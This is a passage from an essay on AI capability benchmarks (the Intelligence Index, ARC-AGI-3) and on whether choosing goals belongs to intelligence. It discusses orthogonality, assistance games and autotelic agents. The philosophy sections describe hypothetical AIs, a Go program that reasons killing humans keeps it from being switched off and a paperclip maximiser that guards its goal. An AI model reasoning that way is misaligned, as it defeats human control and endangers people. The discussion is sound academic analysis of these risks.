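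The tests fall into four categories, each worth 25%: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. HLE-Diamond and CritPt each have a weight of 10%, but HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions and the CritPt subset has 40, so one CritPt physics problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. Within AA-Omniscience, answering correctly has a weight of 10% and not making up answers has 5%. A customer for whom a false answer does more harm than a missing one might prefer to reverse these weights.

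How Artificial Analysis scales a benchmark's scores also affects how much that benchmark counts in the index. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a score first used in chess that rises when a player beats its opponents. To fit this rating into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Because AA-Briefcase has an official weight of 15%, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to a model's index score. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that effect without changing the official weight.

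AI models also decide much of what counts as success. In AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge whether a submission meets each requirement and which of two submissions has the better analysis and presentation. All three companies have models in the ranking, and Artificial Analysis spreads the judging across the three to reduce bias towards any one model family.

Artificial Analysis publishes the index's weights but withholds many of its tasks. Half of the weight is on tests it labels as private. When it doubled the private share of an earlier version to 40%, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that private tests make the results harder for developers to game. That is a good reason, since a model that has trained on the questions gets a meaningless score, but keeping the tests private also prevents outsiders from examining the goals in them.

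Artificial Analysis calls the index a "holistic measure" of AI capabilities, which could make its choices seem neutral. It also warns that the index has limitations and may not suit every use, and that the tests are mainly in English. It tests 16 languages separately and leaves those results out. According to their descriptions, all nine tests give the model tasks or questions that somebody else has set, rather than having it choose its own goals. Even in AA-Briefcase, where a project runs for weeks, the model receives each task with a description and the names of the files it must produce.

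### What happens when the weights change

The total can be recalculated for a customer who does not need a model to work through typed commands. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives separate weights for six professional fields, and the weights for five of them, including law, finance and healthcare, leave out both Terminal-Bench tests.

Google DeepMind published index totals and both Terminal-Bench scores for five models. The two tests have weights of 10% and 15%. Removing them and scaling the remaining 75% back up to 100% gives

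new total = (old total − 0.10 × Terminal-Bench − 0.15 × Terminal-Bench-Science) ÷ 0.75

For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, this is (59 − 6.52 − 9.72) ÷ 0.75, or 57.0. The other seven tests keep their relative weights.

| Model | Old total | Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench-Science | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 65.2 | 64.8 | 57.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 57.6 |
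| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 57.1 | 52.9 | 48.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | 52.0 | 43.3 | 49.7 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trades places with Gemini 4 Carbon to take first, and Claude Fable 5.1 trades places with Gemini 4 Argon to take fourth.

The old totals are whole numbers, so rounding could affect these results. Carbon's exact lead over Opus was somewhere between 0 and 2 points. Opus overtakes it only if the lead was below about 1.4, so the change at the top is likely but not certain. Fable overtakes Argon unless Argon's lead was above about 1.95 points, so that change is almost certain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stays third in any case.

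The new weights only reorder models that were already within a point or so of each other, and the bottom two are still not close to the top three. The weights therefore matter to a buyer choosing between Opus and Carbon, but one choosing between Opus and Fable can mostly ignore this change.

Choosing different tests can have a larger effect. Google DeepMind's table also includes the Vals Index, a composite from another evaluation company. Argon scores 69.2% on that index and Astra 65.0%, although Astra is seven points ahead on the Artificial Analysis index.

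### Disclosure, reweighting and fixed goals

One defence of GDPval, the AGI definition and the Intelligence Index is that many of their choices are documented. Readers can recalculate the Intelligence Index only because Artificial Analysis publishes its weights. Disclosure also lets people dispute the choices. In the company's healthcare index, for example, medical knowledge has 2.5 times the weight of not making things up, and a hospital could reasonably want a stricter weighting. The ratio is only about 1.7 in the finance index, and the economics index gives no separate weight to avoiding made-up answers.

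Another reply is that users can choose their own weights. The professional indexes show how useful this can be, and a single total can conceal large differences. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of AI model designs, calculated separate results for Mistral Large 4. Its total was 26, but it scored 40.6 on knowledge work and 13.0 on science, so a business that wants reports would rate it much higher than a laboratory that wants research help.

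In practice, users often lack the scores they need. Only 15 of the 110 entries in Raschka's gallery had a total for version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index in early November 2026. Changing the weights also can't account for an ability that none of the tests measure. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describes goal-directed behaviour as including the ability to form objectives as well as to understand and achieve them. The index has no test of forming objectives, so users who care about that ability can't give it more weight.

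The best defence of goal-relative metrics is that a fixed goal makes scores comparable, which is a good reason to fix goals when testing how well models pursue them. GDPval's graders can compare two products because both were made for the same request. If one model chose to write a legal memo and another chose to design a brochure, the graders could not easily tell whether the better product came from a more capable model or an easier project.

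Scores are comparable only while the tests stay the same. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index has changed several times in 2026, partly because models had mastered some of the older tests. Three Artificial Analysis publications give GPT-6 Astra different scores: *GPT-6 Astra vs GLM-5.2* lists 61 on version 4.1.1, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported 53 on September 9, and *GPT-6 Astra* now lists 57.

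Astra and Fable had the same score in September, but Astra leads 57 to 49 on version 5.0. Changes to the tests may not explain the whole gap, since Raschka notes that Artificial Analysis also revises individual models' results. Since version 4.1.1, it has removed tests including its own version of GDPval, on which Astra had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

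## Is choosing goals part of intelligence?

The Intelligence Index and the ten-ability definition of AGI both leave out the choice of goals. Whether that is a gap depends on what intelligence is. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) use "instrumentality thesis" to mean the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. If the thesis is right, judging which goals are worth having is a separate ability, and a test of intelligence need not measure it. The paper rejects the thesis, but the case for it is strong.

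### The case for the instrumental view

The classic argument comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." People learn by reasoning what exists and what causes what, but Hume held that this knowledge moves them only if they already want something. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and without that wish the arithmetic would not motivate him. Since reason cannot produce a motive, Hume concluded that it cannot oppose one either.

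Hume thought a desire was unreasonable only if it rested on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chose means that would not achieve the end. Otherwise, in his view, it is not contrary to reason even to prefer the destruction of the whole world to scratching a finger. Scholars dispute whether Hume thought this was all there is to rational action. According to Piper's *Hume on Rational Final Ends* (1988), many have tried to show that he did not, partly because the view counts some irresponsible or unstable behaviour as rational.

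The modern version, the orthogonality thesis, is narrower and easier to defend. Bostrom (2012) introduced it in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, a final goal being something the agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so an extremely intelligent machine could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on an island. He allows a few exceptions, such as that a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

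The orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume's claim that beliefs alone cannot motivate. Even if some beliefs about what is good do motivate people by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never form them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own future in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit called this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be superb at planning.

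This concession means that Bostrom does not have to defend the view that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality. Some philosophers hold that view, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* notes, appears to threaten the authority of morality. Bostrom can accept that people reason about ends, well or badly, as long as that ability is not what he calls intelligence.

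The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, supports it partly by pointing to theoretical agents such as AIXI, which would pursue any reward function they were given. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people move too easily from this possibility to conclusions about how likely hostile AI is. Similarly, even if the abilities to choose and pursue goals can exist separately, they might still occur together in most real systems, in which case a score for goal pursuit would be a fair guide to both. We would have to test both abilities to find out.

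In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter accept that an agent with no objective could be intelligent in some abstract sense, but argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This is a good reason for a test to require that the agent have a goal, but not for somebody else to supply it. A chess player who decides to spend the afternoon composing chess puzzles shows plenty of observable intelligence if the puzzles are good. The tester also has to find out what the player was trying to do, which is inconvenient but often possible.

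### How far instrumental skill reaches

Hume called the desire for a subgoal "secondary" because it vanishes once people learn that the subgoal won't help them get what they want. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns but to protect its final goals, since an agent that will want something different tomorrow is less likely to achieve what it wants today. Choosing good subgoals is therefore part of intelligence even on the strictest instrumental view, and a tester can score it without settling whether choosing final goals is too.

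In a hypothetical case, a town council asks an AI system to prevent as many deaths as possible with a budget that can pay for only one of two projects. Road barriers would save 18 people. Vaccinating the elderly would save 50 if the vaccine works against the local strain, and nobody if it does not. The vaccine has a 50% chance of working, so it would save 25 people on average, and a competent system would choose it.

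A better system realises that a cheap laboratory test could show in advance whether the vaccine works. If it does, the council pays for the vaccine and saves 50 people. If not, it pays for the barriers and saves 18. The average is then

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 18 = 34

The laboratory test was not on the council's list, so the system generated a goal as well as selecting one. The new goal is still easy to score, because it is worth nine extra lives by the council's standard.

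Now suppose the council cares about years of life instead of the number of deaths. The people the barriers would save have about 50 years left to live, and those the vaccine would save have about 10.

| Plan | Average lives saved | Average years of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 18 | 900 |
| Vaccine | 25 | 250 |
| Laboratory test, then vaccine if it works and barriers if not | 34 | 700 |

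The barriers are now the best choice whatever the laboratory finds, so the test that seemed worthwhile before is a waste of money. The facts about roads and vaccines are the same in both columns. A system could calculate every number in the table correctly and still have no basis in those numbers for preferring one column to the other.

The council might reply that it wants whatever its residents want. Choosing the column would then be an instrumental question too, and a tester could check the system's answer with a survey. But satisfying the residents would then be the final goal, and the tester would have to assume that goal to score the answer, since any such score requires assuming some goal.

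Hume's first exception extends the scorable part to some final goals. In his example, he wants a fruit because he believes it is delicious, and stops wanting it when somebody convinces him that it is not. A historian who longs to find a lost manuscript for its own sake should likewise drop that goal after learning that nobody ever wrote it. A tester can check whether a system drops a goal when the belief behind it turns out to be false, and even Hume could accept this as a test of goal revision.

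All of this assumes that testers can tell final goals from subgoals, which is harder in real cases than in invented ones. Bostrom suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. A researcher may not know whether she studies crystals out of curiosity or to get a better job. To score her choice of project as a subgoal, testers would first have to decide which final goal it serves.

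### A definition with consequences

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning one that, like health, both describes and evaluates. Because calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it, they argue that every definition of intelligence contains value judgements. Leaving the ability to judge goals out of the definition is one such value judgement. In their view, this omission prepares the way for machines that optimise their designers' goals and cannot question them. They ask readers to imagine machines that form their own opinions about whether an assigned goal is worthwhile, and that can dissent.

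How to define intelligence is a choice, and Bostrom more or less says so. He focuses on instrumental skill because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and for that purpose it matters little whether their behaviour deserves approval. A different purpose calls for a different definition. For example, a laboratory deciding whether to let a model set its research programme would want to know how well the model judges which goals are worth pursuing.

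But a definition that included the judgement of ends would also be a value choice, so being a value choice is not enough reason to reject the narrower definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support the broader definition mainly with a view about which machines would be worth building, and machines that can reject their final goals carry an obvious safety risk. Someone could fully share their hopes for such machines and still call the ability to question goals something other than intelligence, such as wisdom.

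Psychologists' usage also leaves the question open. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, thought the fundamental faculty in intelligence was judgement, which he also called good sense and initiative. Initiative seems to involve more than carrying out a task well. Legg and Hutter still group Binet's definition with others that they think reflect a perspective similar to their own.

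### One word, two meanings

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse defenders of the instrumental view of changing the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument's two premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

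Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. Bostrom defines superintelligence as far exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which serves a given goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow.

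They then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, so a mind that surpassed people in every domain should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, but they are no threat because they have no information about the world beyond the board.

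To become dangerous, a game-playing program would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. In the standard argument, this system can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but it never has the thought that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the system could have the first thought but not the second.

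They illustrate the two kinds of intelligence with a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out orders, and a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may give up a battle to win the war. The general's task is harder, but not clearly different in kind. She retreats because retreating helps to win the war, so she has changed a subgoal and kept her final goal. They give a better example, in which an adult playing chess with a young child may decide that winning is not the point and let the child win. A defender of the instrumental view could still say that the adult had wanted a game they would both enjoy all along.

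Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies along these lines, arguing that all intelligence is instrumental. His example is an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. If something prompts it to consider protecting ecosystems instead, it can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. It will almost always find that keeping its goal leads to more. The exceptions are odd cases, such as a more powerful AI threatening to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopts the new goal, and promising to maintain a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips if it does. The first AI would then change its final goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

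According to Häggström, such a machine would know about ethics but not care. It could work out, for example, that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments. He also argues that intelligence involves rejecting false statements as well as accepting true ones. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing all humans does not have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, so a very intelligent Go player would reject the claim that it does.

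This reply successfully separates understanding a moral view from being moved by it, but it deals poorly with apparent counterexamples. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't recognise that protecting ecosystems was a better goal and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its true final goal. No behaviour could refute a theory defended this way, and Häggström acknowledges "a bit of circularity" in it.

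Häggström also sets out three claims that, if all true, would prove him wrong: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical, and philosophers disagree about all three. On the first, Wallace and Kiesewetter's *Practical Reason* (2024) contrasts realists, who believe that there are facts about what people have reason to do, with expressivists, who think that judgements about these reasons express desires or plans.

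Scoring a system's judgement about goals requires only the first two conditions, that there are right answers about which goals are worth having and that agents can learn them. An examiner who knew those answers could mark the system's responses as on any other exam. Predicting how the system would behave also requires the third condition, that agents who learn the right answers are moved by them. A system could pass the exam without being moved by what it knew, as a thief can pass an exam in ethics, so a high score would be poor evidence that it would pursue good goals.

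### Does a given goal limit generality?

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object to the instrumental view on different grounds. They start from Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. They argue that setting a goal means setting a problem, and that an intelligence limited to problems somebody has already set is not fully general. In their view, intelligence begins earlier, when the agent forms or identifies the problems. They consider whether a "universal goal" that covered all others could remove this limit, but call the idea absurd because whatever the agent did for one part of such a goal would harm another part.

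Legg and Hutter's measure adds up an agent's scores from separate environments, each with its own goal. The point about a universal goal is correct, but this measure does not use one, so the goals can conflict without causing a problem. Nobody can maximise both right and wrong guesses in the same game, but an agent can play the Two Coins Game on one occasion and its reverse on another, and a good learner does well at both. The total score measures how well the agent adapts to different goals, which is a coherent thing to measure.

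This reply does not refute the claim that problems have to come from somewhere. Weinbaum and Veitas want to study how an agent, its surroundings and its goals take shape together, as they do in a developing child. This breadth has a serious drawback, since they describe open-ended intelligence as a concept that "can never be spoken of clearly", which makes it hard to see how anyone would use it to compare two systems.

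Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, draw a more usable distinction between whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether its criteria for success come from the agent itself. They draw on enactive theories, which explain perception and thought through an agent's active interaction with its surroundings. A system that learns from examples labelled by people meets neither condition. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards, meets the first because it can tell from experience how well it is doing, but not the second, because its reward function still comes from outside.

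In enactive theories, an organism's criteria come from its need to keep itself alive. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what the equivalent would be for a machine, but suggest battery state, intact hardware or learned competence as possibilities. But an animal does not choose to need food, and a robot that looked after its battery for its own sake would likewise have criteria of its own without having judged whether they were worth having. This kind of autonomy is therefore not the same as being good at choosing goals.

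Robert Sternberg's "successful intelligence" is the skill of achieving whatever a person wants in life. He notes that one person may want good grades while another wants to be an actress or a basketball player. Each person sets the goal, rather than the test designer. But successful intelligence covers only how skilfully people pursue their goals, not how well they choose them, so it is a version of the instrumentality thesis with personal goals.

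Personal goals also make scores harder to compare. Someone who wants only to watch television every evening will probably succeed, and someone who wants to cure a disease will probably fail. A plain success rate would favour the first person, much as it favoured GPT-5's one easy recipe in the potion game. Sternberg's definition refers to skill, so a tester could adjust for each goal's difficulty. But difficulty is a poor substitute for worth, because some very hard goals, such as memorising a telephone directory, have little value.

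### Measuring good judgement under another name

Defenders of the instrumental view can answer most of these objections by saying that wisdom and good values matter but can be tested separately. Bostrom already distinguishes intelligence from "rationality", a word that some philosophers use in a more demanding sense. *Arguing orthogonality published form* argues that even "intelligence" has too many connotations, and suggests "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" instead. A developer could publish separate scores for efficiency and for judgement about goals, and readers would learn more from these than from one combined score.

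Some philosophers doubt that choosing goals can be cleanly separated from pursuing them. *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Immanuel Kant's position, argues that people are required to take the means to their ends only if other principles direct them to adopt certain ends. If so, a complete theory of what people ought to do must cover ends as well as means. Measuring a skill does not require such a theory. For example, a locksmith can test how good a burglar is at opening locks without deciding whether the burglar ought to open them.

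The answer is therefore logically sound, but it works in practice only if somebody produces the second score. The AGI definition of Hendrycks and colleagues does not include one, so a system could reach the 100% that "signifies AGI" without being tested on whether its goals were worth pursuing. The first score's label also matters. People who read that GPT-5 is 57% efficient would want to know what it is efficient at, but an "AGI Score" of 57% gives them little reason to ask.

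## Does withholding the objective test an agent's ability to set goals?

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation claims that its well-known benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests something like the choice of goals. The benchmark, launched in March 2026, is a set of puzzle games whose players are not told the rules or what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, lists "goal-setting" as one of the four abilities that the games test, along with exploration, modelling and planning. The games follow co-founder François Chollet's 2019 view of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

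### Games without instructions

Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses a key, undoes the last move or selects a cell, though each game allows only some of these actions. Nothing moves between turns, so the player can think for as long as it likes. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough that random play occasionally wins it, because players have to learn the basics there without words.

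In a game called cd82, the player can rotate a container and dip it to apply paint. The aim is to recreate a target pattern shown in the top-left corner, but nothing explains this. The player has to try the controls, see what they do and guess what the pattern is for.

Designers at the foundation's studio made the games by hand. They avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that players could not rely on cultural knowledge. There are 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of the ten completed on their first encounter.

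ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%", meaning that people can solve every game, not that a typical person would get full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### How the score works

The score compares how many actions the agent and people need to finish each level. If *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the agent's count, the score for a level is

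*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning does not lower the score. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 1%, compared with 10% without squaring. The cap of 1.15 prevents an agent from making up for poor play on other levels by finding an unusual shortcut on one. The paper's text gives the maximum level score as 115%, but the printed formula allows up to 132% because it applies the cap before squaring.

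In an official test, the agent in this example would actually score zero. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, which is 50 actions here.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. The foundation wanted to penalise blind trial and error, and this scoring does so, but it also allows an agent that wins every level to rank below one that never finishes the game.

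According to OpenAI, models are not told how the foundation will score them and cannot see their score as they play. After each action, they receive only the new state of the grid and the level they are on. An agent can therefore discover what winning requires, but it cannot discover that the testers also want it to win in few moves.

### From under 1% to 100%

At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models the foundation tested, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July.

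OpenAI then looked into why its model scored so badly. The harness, the software that connected the model to the games, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest moves and notes once the record grew too long. With a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but the foundation later found an even larger effect.

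The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. Its standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The rise between the two models on the standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, is still very large.

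Later models have gone further. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives results under both conditions for two of them:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest standard score, 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Fable 5.2, without naming the harness. In the separate competition, where entrants had to publish their code and run it without internet access, the winning team scored 72.56%.

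With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The best models are now at least as good as an ordinary first-time player at whatever the games measure. If that were goal-setting, this result would be evidence that AI models can choose their own goals.

### What "goal-setting" means here

The foundation has described the ability to set goals in several ways. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, it is the ability to identify "interesting or desirable future states" without instructions, and the agent must decide what to target from its "own intrinsic drive" as well as from cues in the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* page repeats this definition. Its post about the competition's first prizes describes the ability as setting your own goals "when the objective isn't clear". The September report on GPT-6 Astra uses a narrower definition, identifying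 target states "with only sparse rewards". The conclusion of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists the abilities again, but with "goal inference" in place of goal-setting.

Setting a goal and discovering a hidden one are different abilities. In the paint game, an agent looking for a sparse reward has to find out which pattern the designer will accept. An agent with an intrinsic drive could decide that some other pattern would be more interesting to make.

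The games test the second ability. The foundation's system prompt, the standing instruction that every model receives, includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." It leaves out what counts as winning, which a designer has already defined in code. For example, designers who follow the foundation's guide to building a game create one in which the player wins by clicking on every object until none are left. During play, the software reports the number of levels completed and a state such as a win or "game over", so an agent can check its guesses.

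The foundation also had to know the objective to check that the games were fair, because it could not have calculated the chance of winning if each player decided what winning meant. It ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure they could not win the later levels by luck, and it rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

An agent that ignored the target in cd82 and painted its own pattern would score zero on that level, however good the pattern was. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored zero on the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model had learned by its sixth move how to rotate the container and apply paint, but never worked out that it should copy the target. As in the reversed coin game, the two cases get the same score, although a reader of the replay can tell them apart.

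The foundation treated its human testers in a similar way. It paid people at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. A few moved quickly through the games, often giving up on hard ones to attempt more easy ones. This might have been a sensible strategy, since every completed game paid the same $5. The foundation concluded that these testers had misunderstood the incentives, and it excluded their sessions. That was reasonable for a study of how efficiently people solve each game, but it removed some of the few people in the data who had visibly chosen for themselves which goals to pursue.

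### The case for the label

Someone could defend the term "goal-setting" by pointing to subgoals. Before a player knows how to win, it has to decide what to find out, such as what a button does or whether two shapes can touch. Nobody gives it these questions, and a player that chooses good ones will finish sooner, so the score does reward a kind of goal generation.

Withholding the objective makes ARC-AGI-3 a broader test than one that states it, but a subgoal helps the score only if it leads to a win in few moves. Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions, and an agent spends 10 actions examining something irrelevant to winning before completing the level in another 10. The ratio of baseline actions to agent actions is 0.5, which is squared to give a score of 25% for that level, even if the agent learned something interesting about how the game works.

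The score also depends on several abilities besides choosing subgoals. Changing how GPT-6 Astra's memory worked raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9% on the same games, with the same hidden objectives. A model could therefore score low on the standard harness because it forgot what it had learned, even if it had understood the aim.

Conversely, an agent can win a level without understanding the game. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work, but the model carried the mistake into the second level and never recovered.

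In another game, cn04, the same model found a useful way to rotate and place a shape, then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the objective. If it had noticed this and tried something else, its goal would still have been to win, and only its belief about how to win would have changed, even though this would have looked like goal revision. Dropping a goal because it is no longer worth achieving is a separate ability, which these games cannot reward.

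ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests whether an agent can infer a goal, along with exploration, memory and efficient play. This makes it harder and more realistic in one respect than most benchmarks in the Intelligence Index, because agents at work often face unfamiliar software that nobody has explained. It does not test whether an agent can choose or generate a final goal.

ARC Prize largely accepts this limit. It describes the games' mechanics and goals as "closed-ended" and does not regard GPT-6 Astra's result as proof of AGI. It is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation. Faisal reports that the foundation aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

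### Inferring what a person wants

Outside games, a hidden goal is usually something a person has in mind. When a user asks an assistant to "sort out my trip", some result would make the user happy, but there is no equivalent of a game's level counter to confirm that the assistant has found it. The assistant has to work from what the user says and does, including the user's answers to any questions it asks.

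The standard formal model of this situation is an assistance game, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have proposed as a basis for designing safe AI. In the game, a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each function the person might have. Because the reward is shared, the machine does well only if the person gets what they want. It therefore has a reason to learn what to aim for by watching the person's choices, asking questions and accepting corrections.

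In this framework, an agent can work out when a question is worth asking. Suppose a user's last meeting of the day has moved an hour later, and an assistant could change the user's train to match. If the user wants the change, it is worth 10 points. If not, making it costs 20. Asking first costs 1 point for the interruption, whatever the answer. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the change, the expected values are

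change without asking: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20

ask first: 10*p* − 1

do nothing: 0

| Probability that the user wants it | Change without asking | Ask first | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.5 | −0.5 | 0 | do nothing |
| 50% | −5 | 4 | 0 | ask first |
| 98% | 9.4 | 8.8 | 0 | change without asking |

Asking is best whenever the probability is between 10% and 95%. Giving credit for every clarifying question would therefore reward an assistant for pestering people about things it should already know, while giving credit only for finished work would reward it for guessing. To score the assistant fairly, the tester needs to know how much a mistake and an interruption would each matter to this particular user, which is part of the user's goal.

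A user's behaviour does not always reveal their goal. A person who always takes the early train may like arriving early or may never have noticed the later one. Both explanations fit the same bookings, but the person would need different help in each case. To choose between them, the machine needs assumptions about how people make mistakes, and if those are wrong, it can infer the wrong goal with high confidence.

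Existing tests make the problem easier by fixing the answer in advance. In Xu and Wu's robot-arm experiment, dividing the success rate on vaguer requests by the rate on full instructions therefore gives a rough estimate of goal inference alone. If the tasks the robot understood were as hard to carry out as the rest, it understood about 88% of the requests that described only an end state (33.5 ÷ 38.0) and 60% of those that expressed only an intent (22.8 ÷ 38.0). ARC-AGI-3 has no condition in which the agent learns the objective at the start, so its scores do not allow the same calculation.

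The robot's only output was arm movements, so it could not ask what the person meant. The version of GDPval with shortened prompts is closer to office work, but its score also depended only on the finished product. Neither test measured whether a model asks when it should, an ability that matters a great deal in an assistance game.

Both tests also assume that the person already has a complete goal. A user who asks for help with a holiday may not have decided whether cost matters more than comfort. If the assistant asks, the user may decide only then, and the wording of the question could affect the decision. The basic assistance game does not model this, because it assumes the person's reward function exists from the start. A tester could ask users afterwards whether they were satisfied, but a high rating would not show that the assistant had inferred a goal, because the assistant might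 have helped to create it.

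## How do agents that generate their own goals work, and how are they scored?

Autotelic agents start without a goal and set their own, whereas agents in ARC-AGI-3 and assistance games work towards a goal that somebody else already has. A typical autotelic agent is a simulated robot or character in a small world of objects, with no assigned task or outside reward. Its designers hope it will build up a wide range of skills by practising the goals it sets itself, as children do in play.

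Many older curiosity methods instead reward an agent for meeting situations it predicted badly, so the agent looks for surprises without representing any goal. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) places both these methods and goal generation in a long line of attempts to let agents select their own experience.

In the survey that defined a goal as a pair, Colas and colleagues list four things that an autotelic agent might learn: how to represent goals, which representations count as valid goals, which goal to pursue next, and how to tell that it has reached one. They call an agent autotelic if it chooses which goal to pursue next, so an agent that picks from an engineer's list qualifies even though it doesn't generate its goals.

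Colas and colleagues classify 27 systems in their survey. In 12 of them, engineers wrote both the goal representations and the reward functions. Another nine learn to represent goals but use a reward function written by engineers. Only six learn both.

### The learning loop

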